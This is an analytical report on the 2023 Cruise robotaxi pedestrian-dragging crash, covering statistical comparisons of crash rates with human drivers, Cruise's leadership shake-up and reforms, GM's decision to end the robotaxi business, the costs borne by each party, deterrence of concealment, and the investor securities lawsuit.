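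Investors have also sued for securities fraud in Michigan, alleging that Cruise misrepresented what its robotaxis could do and how ready they were for commercial use. In a dispute over whether the investors can sue as a class, Cruise argued that the lead plaintiffs had no standing (Law360, *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*).

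## Did the crash show that Cruise's cars were unsafe?

The crash showed that Cruise's cars shared a dangerous fault, but not that they hurt people more often than human drivers do. When Kyle Vogt and Gil West kept the fleet running the next day, they were thinking about how often the cars did harm. They regarded the crash as extremely rare and pointed to the fleet's more than five million driverless miles. The DMV focused on what the cars might do after hitting someone, and inferred from one maneuver that they were unsafe.

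### What can five million miles show?

One serious pedestrian injury in five million miles works out at 0.2 per million miles, but a single event is a poor guide to the long-run rate. If such injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Let μ be the number expected in five million miles. The 95 percent interval runs from the μ at which one or more injuries would have a 2.5 percent chance to the μ at which one or none would:

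1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by five gives a range of about 0.005 to 1.1 injuries per million miles. The record is therefore consistent with Cruise's cars seriously injuring a pedestrian as rarely as once every 200 million miles or as often as once every 900,000 miles.

Nobody had died in a crash with a driverless Cruise car, but this was almost no evidence of safety. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.26, human drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths in five million miles. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have had a better than even chance of killing no one over that distance. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the human one, Cruise would have had to drive about 240 million miles without a death. A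 RAND study quoted by Bruce Schneier in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier on Security) likewise put the distance needed in the hundreds of millions of miles.

The crash could well have been as rare as Vogt and West thought, but they had no way to know that from the mileage.

### Was it the first pedestrian injury?

Cruise claimed in its defense that this was the first pedestrian injury in its five million driverless miles. That was probably wrong. NHTSA's closing file counts three pedestrian collisions with injuries but dates only the crash of 2 October. However, its table lists two injury crashes under a source other than Cruise's data or complaints to the agency, and these are almost certainly the crashes in the two reports that prompted the investigation. One report was about the crash of 2 October. The other has a lower report number, so Cruise probably filed it earlier. The claim may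 still be true of serious injuries.

NHTSA did not know how many people Cruise's cars had hit or nearly hit. When it opened the investigation, it called the number of relevant pedestrian incidents "unknown", according to 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*. Emails from the San Francisco mayor's office suggested that one reason was the lack of an easy way for the public to report unsafe driving by automated cars to the agency.

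A later count allows a rough comparison with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the descriptions in companies' crash reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 to identify crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Driverless Cruise cars had two such crashes with pedestrians. Human drivers in four metropolitan areas would have had about 0.4 in five million miles on roads other than freeways. If Cruise's true rate were the same, the chance of two or more such crashes would be about 7 percent. This is at most a mild warning sign, because Cruise drove mainly in San Francisco, which has far more pedestrians than most of those areas.

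### Did Cruise's cars crash more than human drivers?

Cruise claimed that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, 94 percent fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 74 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) worked with Virginia Tech, GM and Cruise on the research behind the human benchmark. UMTRI's notice about it, *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), came out five days before the crash. The study covered 5.6 million miles driven by ride-hail cars in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. A large fleet with simple crash detection had 36.2 crashes per million miles, and a small fleet with finer instruments had 50.5. The combined estimate was 64.9, higher than either.

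Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* explains that a statistical model, which Cruise developed itself, corrected for crashes that one method or the other had missed. This is sound in principle, but the estimate will be too high if researchers fail to match records of the same crash. Suppose two methods each find 20 crashes in the same cars, and 10 of these are identified as the same crashes. Each method then seems to catch about half of all crashes, so the estimated total is about 40. If 16 were really the same and the researchers failed to match six of them, the true total is about 25.

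Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, suspected this kind of error. They also questioned how the benchmark's creators had decided which crashes happened inside San Francisco. Their own comparison used state and federal data on driving in the city. It found that Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles in 2020, while driverless Cruise cars had 58.6 when giving free rides and 63.9 when charging for them.

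Cruise therefore looks about four times worse than a human driver against Uber's benchmark of 15.5, but about average against its own benchmark of 64.9.

Chen and Shladover's figures probably make Cruise look less safe than it was. Companies had to report any contact to NHTSA, however slight, while Uber drivers may not have told Uber about every scrape. The mileage also looks incomplete, at only 727,000 miles up to August 2023, although Cruise had passed five million by early October. If the crash count covered driving that the mileage left out, the rates are too high. Chen and Shladover thought the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

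Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, examined crashes from December 2021 to November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that she found up to 30 crashes per million miles for Cruise. Her figure for average human drivers, 2.2, is close to the national rate of crashes reported to police, so comparing it with Cruise's 30 exaggerates the difference. The comparison with ride-hail drivers is fairer, but none of the differences are statistically significant, according to Land Line.

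| Source | Crashes counted | Cruise, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | All, with an estimate of missed ones | Not given | Not given | 64.9 (ride-hail) |
| Chen and Shladover | All reported | 58.6 and 63.9 | 14.1 | 15.5 (Uber) |
| Land Line, on Cummings | All reported | Up to 30 | About 10 | Almost 14 (ride-hail); 2.2 (average) |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco area | Reportable to police | Not calculated | 1.6 | 2.4 |

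Teoh and colleagues did not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because the company did not publish the mileage they needed. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were possibly worth reporting to the police, including 27 that more clearly were. Dividing those counts by Cruise's own round figure of five million miles gives 8.2 crashes per million miles, or 5.4 if only the 27 clearer cases are included. Both rates are well above the human rate of 2.4 in the San Francisco area, though that area includes quieter suburbs.

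But other drivers caused most of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Cruise car the main contributor in six of the 41 and possibly in three more, or 1.2 to 1.8 crashes per million miles. If human drivers are mainly responsible for half the crashes they are in, as Cruise assumed for its benchmark, their comparable rate in the area is about 1.2. On this measure, Cruise's cars were about as good as human drivers or somewhat worse, rather than 94 percent better.

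A car that drives oddly gets hit more often, so it can contribute to crashes for which other drivers are blamed. Cummings found that other vehicles had hit the automated car from behind in nearly half of the crashes she studied, about twice the share for human drivers, and she suspected needless braking. Such braking can explain only some of Cruise's more serious crashes, because only seven of the 41 were front-to-rear, while 12 were side-on collisions of the kind common at intersections.

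### Remote help and children

Two press reports in late 2023 raised doubts that could not be resolved using crash rates. The *New York Times* reported that remote staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to Michigan Public (2023). Vogt replied that the figure measured how often a car opened a remote assistance session, and that the car often resolved the problem before anyone looked. He said cars were in remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, Teslarati reported.

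The two figures are compatible. At an average of 10 mph, a car covers 2.5 to 5 miles in 15 to 30 minutes, and 2 to 4 percent of that time is 18 to 72 seconds. Frequent short requests for help are not dangerous in themselves, but they mean that Cruise's safety record depended on its staff as well as its cars.

It is hard to say whether Cruise's cars needed more help from remote staff than its competitors' cars did. For its *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation in 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervened, and all seven refused to answer.

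In the other report, *The Intercept* found from internal documents that Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting children. This was more worrying than the remote assistance figures. Children are a small share of the people a robotaxi encounters in a city center at night, so a fleet could drive a long way with this weakness before hurting a child.

### What does the larger record of 2026 add?

According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. That is about 40 times Cruise's total and enough to measure ordinary crash rates well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes findings that, over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to police.

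*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed follow-up by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance data covering 25.3 million miles showed 92 percent fewer injury claims.

Waymo employees wrote the follow-up, so the insurance institute's preprint is a useful check, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 percent. Injuries also fell partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

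Cruise can't take credit for any of this, because its software and operation were different. If anything, it makes Cruise look worse, since a competitor was doing better in the same city. Two of Cruise's 41 crashes and two of Waymo's 64 caused serious injuries, but Waymo's cars had driven about ten times as far. These numbers are small, and the severity of seven of Waymo's crashes is unknown.

Even Waymo's 50 million miles were too few to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

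### Why can one failure be decisive?

The right unit for judging the pullover maneuver is people hit, not miles driven, because miles in which a car hits no one don't test what it does with a person underneath it. NHTSA's file has five pedestrian collisions, and in one of them the car dragged the person. That is one in five collisions, compared with one in five million miles. The rate per collision is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 72 percent, but even the low end is alarming for something this harmful.

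The cause of the dragging mattered more than the number of incidents. If a technician had fitted a sensor badly, the other 949 cars running the software might have been fine. But Exponent found nothing broken in the car. Koopman noted this and called such a problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that a system works as built but cannot handle the situation. Any other Cruise car with the same inputs would presumably have done the same, and good driving elsewhere in the fleet was not evidence against that.

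In Cruise's defense, the dragging followed an unusual chain of events, which its engineers could reasonably expect not to recur for a long time. But the same fault could cause harm in any collision that the software misread while a person was still under or beside the car, and nobody knew how many other chains of events could lead to one.

The DMV was therefore right to treat one maneuver as evidence about the whole fleet. The maneuver did not show that Cruise's cars drove badly in general, but the DMV's order did not depend on that. A company can also correct a shared fault in every car at once, so the crash was much weaker evidence about the cars after Cruise updated its software. Driving more miles would have shown little about whether the update worked. To test it, Cruise would have had to stage collisions in simulation and, using dummies, on a closed track, with the body in many different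 positions.

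## What happened to Cruise's leaders, staff and owner?

Cruise stopped all its driverless cars three days after California suspended its permits and never returned the cars to service. Over the next 14 months it replaced most of its leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff, and then GM ended the robotaxi business.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA that it is pausing driverless service everywhere |
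| November 2023 | Kyle Vogt resigns as chief executive |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces a 24 percent staff cut, and much of its senior leadership leaves |
| April 2024 | Human-driven Cruise cars return to the road in Phoenix |
| 25 June 2024 | GM names Marc Whitten chief executive of Cruise |
| 10 December 2024 | GM announces that it will stop funding the robotaxis |
| Early 2025 | Cruise lays off nearly half of its remaining staff |
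| March 2026 | GM starts testing a new automated driving system on highways |

### The pause and the departures

Cruise presented the nationwide pause as its own choice. In an email to NHTSA, it wrote that no new incident had prompted the pause and that it wanted to "rebuild public trust". The pause was voluntary in Arizona and Texas, but not in California. Cruise at first planned to keep running cars with safety drivers, then stopped those too.

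Vogt and another co-founder resigned. Cruise also fired nine executives, including its chief operating officer and its chief legal and policy officer, Claims Journal (2024) reported. According to Quinn Emanuel, 11 people who were directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators had left by late January 2024.

Cruise announced the layoffs almost six weeks before Quinn Emanuel finished its report. The law firm never interviewed several contractors and remote assistance staff, and did not think it needed to. But these were the people most likely to have noticed the dragging first, so Cruise should have let the lawyers talk to them before it cut staff.

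Craig Glidden, previously GM's general counsel, became Cruise's president, and Steve Kenner became chief safety officer. Whitten, the new chief executive, had worked on Microsoft's Xbox (Liedtke, 2024). The post had been vacant for seven months when GM named him. At the start of October 2024, Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise had resumed development work on public roads in California.

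### Who was in charge after the crash?

Quinn Emanuel wrote that there had been "no captain of the ship". Senior leaders missed important meetings, including some with regulators, so each team prepared for its briefing alone. The leaders never met afterwards to compare the four briefings, which would have shown them that only one group of officials had asked about the dragging.

Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, attended the DMV briefing without knowing that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although Matthew Wood, the engineer who played the video, did know. Quinn Emanuel thought that senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have led the briefings, since they were supposed to know what regulators need. That is sensible, but their presence alone would not have been enough, because they would still have had to ask Wood what the car did.

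Vogt kept closer control over what Cruise showed reporters than over what it told regulators. One employee recalled him saying that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval. But he later said he remembered "getting inconsistent reports as to what was shared" during the response.

Quinn Emanuel recommended changes to people, procedures and attitudes. These are the main ones:

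| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Each team prepared its own briefing | A small regulatory team of lawyers, engineers and safety, communications and government affairs staff, reporting to the chief executive with board oversight |
| The crisis management team was too large and had too little power, and Vogt and Gil West disbanded it within a day | A small crisis team with the power to act, which stays in place until the crisis is over |
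| A paralegal prepared the NHTSA reports with little supervision | Approval of every report by a regulatory lawyer and by the chief safety officer or a senior engineer, with prompt amendments |
| Nobody promptly questioned the contractors or remote assistance staff | Investigators on Cruise's own payroll, possibly former police officers |
| Some staff regarded regulators as opponents | Regular training, and new hires who had been senior government officials |

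The rule on approving reports would have fixed a gap in Cruise's review process, but only if it required the engineer's approval. Two lawyers had reviewed the first NHTSA report without adding that the car dragged the pedestrian. An engineer who had studied the car's movements would have had more reason to notice the omission. The rule would have helped most with the ten-day report, which no lawyer had to review.

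The regulatory team might have helped less under the old leadership, because Vogt and his colleagues had left Cruise's press statement uncorrected although they knew it was wrong. If the team had answered only to Vogt, it could have raised the problem and he could have overruled it. Board oversight was therefore the more important half of this proposal, provided the team could reach the board without going through the chief executive.

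### Did Cruise carry out the reforms?

Cruise clearly followed the advice to replace its leaders. It also had a chief safety officer who could have approved crash reports, and it corrected four older reports to NHTSA. It is less clear whether it set up the regulatory team or the smaller crisis team. For seven months after Vogt left, Cruise had no chief executive for such a team to report to.

Kenner, Cruise's chief safety officer, spoke of "improved processes and culture" when the company settled with NHTSA in September 2024, Insurance Journal reported. A chief safety officer would be expected to say so, and Cruise was by then legally required to improve. The four corrected reports are better evidence of improvement, because someone had to go back and look for missing details.

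The publication of the Quinn Emanuel report is also limited evidence of a more open company. Glidden told regulators that Cruise's board had decided to release the report "in full transparency", but a judge had already ordered Cruise to file it with the CPUC by 30 January 2024. Cruise published it five days before that deadline.

None of this shows whether the reforms would have worked in an emergency. Cruise never again had a driverless car on the road, so its crisis team never had to respond to a crash involving one. The consent order also required Cruise to send NHTSA a final compliance report 90 days before the order's basic term ended, according to Newsday. That made the report due in late June 2026. It would be a good source of evidence on what Cruise changed, although it would be Cruise's own account.

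### How much was GM responsible?

GM had the power to supervise Cruise closely. In 2022 it made a $3.45 billion deal for control of Cruise, and the deal ruled out selling Cruise's shares to the public, according to a Fortune headline. Within three months of the crash, Cruise had a new president from GM and most of its old leaders were gone.

Before that, GM had largely left Cruise alone. A parent company can have good reasons for this, especially when it has bought a startup for skills it lacks. But GM had experience reporting safety problems to NHTSA, so it could have supervised the crash reports itself and left the engineering to Cruise.

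In 2015, the year before it bought Cruise, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly safety defect to customers and its regulator. It forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, and an independent monitor was to oversee its safety reporting and public statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. Eight years later, GM had not made sure that Cruise applied any lessons from that case, and a paralegal at the subsidiary was filing crash reports with little supervision.

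Quinn Emanuel, which GM had helped to hire, barely examined GM's supervision of Cruise. It mentioned Cruise's independence in a footnote and published no recommendation that GM change how it supervised the company. When Cruise released the report, it also gave up legal confidentiality for its in-house lawyers' messages about the crash from 2 October to 3 November 2023, but not for its privileged communications with GM. Withholding those may have been ordinary legal caution, but it left outsiders with far more evidence about Cruise's managers than about GM's.

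After the suspensions, GM became much more involved in Cruise. It pressed Cruise to mention the dragging in the 30-day report, and later promised to send representatives to Cruise's meetings with NHTSA. By December 2024, GM had agreements that would raise its stake from about 90 percent to more than 97 percent, and it planned to buy the rest. After the robotaxi service had ended, GM merged the two companies' technical teams, and Cruise lost its remaining independence.

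### Why did GM give up on robotaxis?

When GM announced its decision, it blamed an increasingly competitive market and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). She also said that running one was not GM's core business.

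These reasons are well supported. Cruise had lost money throughout GM's ownership, and GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. Ford had similarly disbanded Argo AI, the driverless car company it owned with Volkswagen, in 2022. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reported that Ford saw no path to profit for several years. Argo had not been through a scandal like Cruise's, so a carmaker could lose interest in robotaxis without one.

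GM also kept Cruise going for more than a year after the crash. It hired a new chief executive for Cruise, tested cars in Houston and other cities, and maintained that it would relaunch the service (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Mathews (2024) wrote the next day that GM's decision to stop funding Cruise came as a surprise. If the crash alone had persuaded GM to leave, leaving at the end of 2023 would have made more sense.

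But the crash had made all of GM's stated problems worse. The market had become more competitive partly because Cruise had spent a year outside it. In August 2023 Cruise and Waymo had won similar rights to charge for rides in San Francisco. By December 2024 Waymo had opened its Los Angeles service to everyone and was preparing to expand to Atlanta, Austin and Miami, while Cruise had no paying passengers. GM had once planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, but it cut Cruise's spending after the crash, KQED reported.

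Cruise had not resumed driverless service even in Arizona or Texas, where it did not need the California permits it had lost. Its own caution and the need to regain the trust of officials and passengers probably held it back there.

GM's reasons and the effects of the crash are easier to compare as parts of one calculation. Let V be the value of a successful robotaxi business, C the further cost of building it and p the chance of success. Continuing is worthwhile only if

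p × V > C, or p > C/V

Suppose the value of success, V, is $30 billion and the cost, C, is $10 billion. GM should continue if the chance of success is better than one in three. Now suppose the crash adds $2 billion to the cost through delay, and Waymo's head start reduces the value to $24 billion. GM now needs a better than one in two chance of success, and the crash has probably lowered that chance. These figures are invented, but they show how a setback could turn an acceptable risk into a bad one without being the only reason to stop.

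The most likely explanation is that robotaxis were already a doubtful investment for GM and that the crash made GM decide sooner. The crash may also have changed what GM decided, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

GM's internal forecasts could settle much of this. If those from the summer of 2023 already showed that Cruise would need more money than GM was willing to spend, the crash mainly affected the timing. If they supported expansion, and the 2024 forecasts were worse mostly because of the delayed relaunch, the crash was decisive. If Cruise was only weeks from recovering its California permits in December 2024, the cost of the business probably mattered more to GM than the permits did.

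### What did GM do with Cruise's technology?

GM moved its self-driving work to privately owned cars. Cruise had about 2,300 employees when GM announced the change, and it laid off nearly half its workforce in early 2025. Whitten left after seven months in the job, along with Kenner and other executives, CBT News reported. Kenner's departure left the reforms without Cruise's chief safety officer about a year after the Quinn Emanuel report.

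At an internal meeting on 6 August 2025, GM's new product chief, Sterling Anderson, revealed a plan to rehire some former Cruise employees, according to CBT News. Anderson had previously run Tesla's Autopilot program. Rashed Haq, who had led AI and robotics at Cruise for more than five years, returned to GM, Deadline Detroit reported.

GM has sold a hands-free system called Super Cruise since 2017, but the driver must keep watching the road. In October 2025, GM announced an "eyes-off" system that would let the driver look away while the car drives itself on highways. GM plans to introduce this system in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV. In October 2026, the company said that pickup trucks and other large SUVs would follow, but gave no date, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026).

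This business suits a carmaker better than a taxi service does, because customers buy the cars and can then pay extra for the software. Claims Journal cited an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that software services can earn margins of 30 to 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for vehicles. But GM has competitors. Sam Abuelsamid, the analyst who commented on the crash in 2023, said that a group of companies was aiming to launch such systems in 2028 (St. John and Householder, 2026, *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*).

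GM may not have left robotaxis for good. Anderson said in June 2026 that private self-driving cars and robotaxis would "ultimately" converge, because GM's system would come to cover the same areas as a robotaxi fleet. Popa (2026), in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*, took this to mean that GM could still run a ride-hailing business. If so, GM objected in 2024 more to paying for a taxi fleet at that time than to robotaxis themselves.

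In March 2026 GM began testing the new system on highways in California and Michigan, with a trained driver in every car. It planned to have more than 200 development vehicles on the road, some driven manually to collect data. GM (2026) said the project also builds on experience from Cruise's more than five million driverless miles. That experience should be most useful later, when GM extends the system from highways to whole journeys, because Cruise drove mainly on city streets.

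Moving aside after a collision will more often be the right choice on a highway than on a city street, because pedestrians are rare on highways and a stopped car is in much more danger from traffic. On city streets, GM will face the same problem Cruise did in deciding whether a car should stay put or move. A person in the driver's seat could get out and look under the car, but only if the car waits.

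## Who stood to gain from fast deployment, and who paid when it failed?

GM and Cruise's managers and staff stood to gain if the robotaxi fleet grew quickly. The pedestrian, who had no share in those gains, suffered the worst harm when the technology failed. Cruise paid her several times more than it paid in fines, but the largest financial losses came from the collapse of the business.

### The rewards for speed

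In October 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade (GM, 2021). GM planned to double its annual revenue, which averaged about $140 billion, so Cruise would have supplied more than a third of the growth. At the same meeting, Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, showed a chart on which the fleet reached at least one million cars by 2030, according to RTTNews' *General Motors' Cruise To Launch 1 Mln Self-driving Cars By 2030* (2021).

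Together, these figures imply about $137 in revenue per car per day, which is plausible for a busy taxi. Reaching the planned fleet size was harder. Cruise had 390 cars in July 2023, so it would have had to double its fleet about every eight months to reach a million by the end of 2030. A one-year pause would have been very expensive on that schedule.

Cruise's leaders also told investors that the hardest engineering was done. Ammann said in 2021 that Cruise had left the "R&D phase". Kyle Vogt, his successor, said in March 2022 that there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". A federal judge later quoted both statements in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (FindLaw), a ruling on a lawsuit by GM's investors. Vogt was right in a narrow sense, because Cruise began charging fares three months later. But charging some fares is much easier than running a profitable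 service, and these statements would have made it awkward to take the cars off the road for more engineering.

Cruise employees also had a financial stake in the company's growth. They received shares as part of their pay, and GM offered to buy those shares every quarter (GM Authority, 2023). The shares did not trade publicly, so employees had no other way to turn them into cash. An employee who planned to sell soon would have gained if bad news came out after the sale. No published message shows that anyone at Cruise acted on this incentive, and employees who kept their shares had a good reason to avoid a scandal.

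Cruise was also competing with Waymo. When it announced layoffs, Cruise told employees that it had planned to enter more than a dozen new cities in 2024. Competition made any pause riskier, since Waymo could win the passengers first. But Waymo was under the same pressure and had a better crash record, so competition alone does not explain what Cruise did.

### Who bore the costs?

The pedestrian's settlement was between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune (2024), which reported it first. The Washington Post's *Cruise settles with person dragged under one of its robotaxis* (2024) confirmed that there was a settlement and dated it to that week in May, while Highways News' *Cruise settles with pedestrian injured in robotaxi incident* put it earlier in the year. The Los Angeles Times (2024) noted that her condition was not publicly known when the news broke, so it is impossible to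 say whether the money covered her losses.

The settlement terms are private, so outsiders can't tell how much Cruise paid for the first impact and how much for the dragging. Cruise may also have paid to avoid a public trial. Police had not caught the Nissan's driver, so the pedestrian could realistically seek money only from Cruise.

San Francisco had already had to deal with stalled cars. It then paid for the rescue, and its officials spent months on the case before the CPUC. The fines went to the state and federal governments, not the city. Mission Local (2024) reported that local critics of driverless cars renewed their objections when they heard about the settlement. The city's streets were free of stalled Cruise cars, but passengers lost a service, and some of the groups that had supported Cruise represented people who cannot drive.

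Most of the employees who lost their jobs had no part in the briefings. The layoffs in early 2025 alone affected about 1,000 people, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters*.

Staff also lost money on their shares. In November 2023 Vogt suspended the buyback, writing that the halt in service had "pushed out" Cruise's timelines for earning revenue (Jin and Bensinger, *GM's Cruise suspends its employee equity program*). Employees worried about their tax bills, and two days later Vogt apologized and promised a limited sale. An outside estimate of the share price then fell from $24.27 to $11.80 in one quarter (Bensinger, 2024, *GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes*).

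Vogt, Gil West and other executives lost their positions. No regulator or prosecutor is known to have fined or charged any of them personally.

GM (2025) reported a $500 million charge for its decision to stop funding the robotaxis. Microsoft, a minority investor with a far smaller stake than GM's, announced a write-down of about $800 million. These charges do not show which company lost more, because GM had already counted most of its spending on Cruise as an expense in earlier years, while Microsoft still had its stake on the books as an asset. Honda dropped a plan to start a driverless taxi service in Japan with Cruise and GM.

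GM's share price fall was about 2.3, 4.8 and 3 percent after three sets of bad news about Cruise in October and November 2023. In November, GM announced that it would buy back $10 billion of its shares. According to GM's annual report, the stock returned about 50 percent in 2024, including dividends, compared with about 25 percent for the S&P 500. Cruise was only one influence on the price, so this does not mean that the crash cost shareholders nothing. But GM was large enough to absorb a failure that ended Cruise as a business.

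### Why is GM's investment not the cost of the crash?

In December 2024 Paul Jacobson, GM's finance chief, referred to "the $10 billion we have already invested" in Cruise, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The fines came to about 0.02 percent of that amount, though the $10 billion is not what the crash cost GM.

| Item | Amount | Did the crash or its handling cause it? |
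|---|---|---|
| Fines | $2.1 million | Yes |
| Reported settlement | $8 million to $12 million | Yes |
| GM's charge for ending the robotaxi business | $500 million | Partly, at most |
| Yearly spending on Cruise in 2024 | About $2 billion | No, though the crash delayed any return on it |
| GM's total investment | At least $10 billion | No |

GM had spent most of its money on Cruise before October 2023, so the crash didn't cause that spending. The money also paid for software, data and skilled staff, some of which GM kept. Cruise might have failed even without the crash, as Ford's driverless car company did.

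The right measure of the loss is the difference between what Cruise would have been worth without the crash and what it was worth afterwards. The best public clue is the 51 percent fall in the staff share price. If Cruise was worth $10 billion beforehand, a figure used only for illustration, a fall of that size would be a loss of about $5.1 billion, or some 2,400 times the fines. The crash may not have caused the whole fall, but even a small part of it would be far larger than the fines.

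The crash did not make closure inevitable. According to Transport Topics, Cruise still planned at the end of 2024 to remove the drivers and charge fares in Texas in early 2025. The delay became a permanent loss when GM decided to stop spending on Cruise.

### Would these penalties deter a company from hiding a crash?

Economists usually analyze deterrence in terms of expected cost, an approach that Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. The expected cost of a fine is its size multiplied by the chance that the offender has to pay it. If Cruise had expected a $2.1 million fine and a 90 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost would have been $1.9 million. Cruise was spending $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, so the expected cost would have equaled roughly eight hours of spending.

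The CPUC's fine of $7,500 for each day Cruise withheld information was even smaller. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* was fair to call the total "measly". A daily fine should give a company a reason to come forward sooner, but this one was too small to do that.

A company also has to consider its permit and its reputation. Let L be the cost of losing the permit and a the chance that an honest report leads to that loss. Disclosure then costs a × L on average. If the company hides the facts, let q be the chance of discovery, F the fine and T the cost of lost trust. Assume that a company caught hiding something always loses its permit. Hiding is cheaper if

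q × (F + L + T) < a × L, or q < a × L / (F + L + T)

The table uses invented figures, with L at $1 billion.

| Fine | Cost of lost trust | Chance that honesty costs the permit | Hiding is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None | 50% | 49.9% |
| $200 million | None | 50% | 41.7% |
| $2 million | $1 billion | 50% | 25.0% |
| $2 million | None | 10% | 10.0% |

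Treating honest companies more leniently has a much larger effect here than making the fine 100 times larger, which has only a modest one. A regulator can promise a short suspension, with clear conditions for return, to a company that reports a fault promptly. The company then loses less by disclosing the fault, and the regulator doesn't have to leave dangerous cars on the road to reward honesty. Regulators can also raise the chance of discovery by requiring companies to hand over complete recordings automatically, much as San Francisco proposed.

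Hiding the dragging would have been a very bad risk for Cruise, because NHTSA had the full video within a day. Deterrence also works only on people who know the facts and expect to bear the consequences, and the paralegal who filed the crash reports did not know about the dragging.

### What happened to the investors' lawsuit?

The investors sued over both Cruise's technology and its account of the crash. The lead plaintiff is a police pension fund from Hollywood, Florida, and the proposed class covers investors who bought GM securities between February 2021 and 8 November 2023. To win, the investors must show that the defendants made important false statements knowingly or recklessly, and that investors lost money when the truth came out.

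On 28 March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar allowed part of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true, so the ruling was not a finding of fraud. A headline on *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*, Law360's case page for the suit, described the case as "trimmed". The outcome of each claim depended heavily on what the defendants had said.

| Subject of the statements | Who still faces the claim | Why the judge dropped other claims |
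|---|---|---|
| Cruise was ready to earn money without more research | Cruise and former Cruise executives | GM's officers had not made these statements |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy, and permits based on it | Cruise, Vogt and West | Too little sign that GM's officers or Ammann knew of the problems |
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Nobody | Investors would take this to mean that nobody was in the car |
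| The cars were safer than human drivers | Nobody | The investors gave no comparable facts about human drivers |
| What the car did on 2 October | Cruise and Vogt | The investors dropped these claims against the others |

Under the engineering standard that defines it, a Level 4 system does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. The investors alleged that cars stranded in traffic had not reached that condition properly, and that remote staff did part of the driving 2 to 4 percent of the time. The second allegation will be harder to prove, because Vogt's figure of 2 to 4 percent covered all time in remote assistance, and staff can advise a car without driving it.

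Kumar found the claim about the crash strong enough to continue because Vogt had insisted on approving everything that went to the press. She saw "no legitimate reason" for Cruise to keep repeating statements it knew to be misleading. Cruise argued that *Forbes* had already revealed the dragging on 6 October, so Cruise's own disclosure on 24 October could not have caused a loss. Kumar rejected this because *Forbes* had reported only a politician's allegation, which Cruise had declined to address.

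One calculation in the ruling is misleading. Cruise had estimated that its software fault could cause a similar collision every 10 million to 100 million miles, and Kumar wrote that this meant 82 to 820 collisions a day. That would require the software to drive about eight billion miles daily, roughly as much as all US vehicles combined. Cruise's driverless cars had covered little more than five million miles in total.

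The investors will also have to separate Cruise's effect on GM's share price from other factors. For example, GM autoworkers were on strike during the first two of the three price falls.

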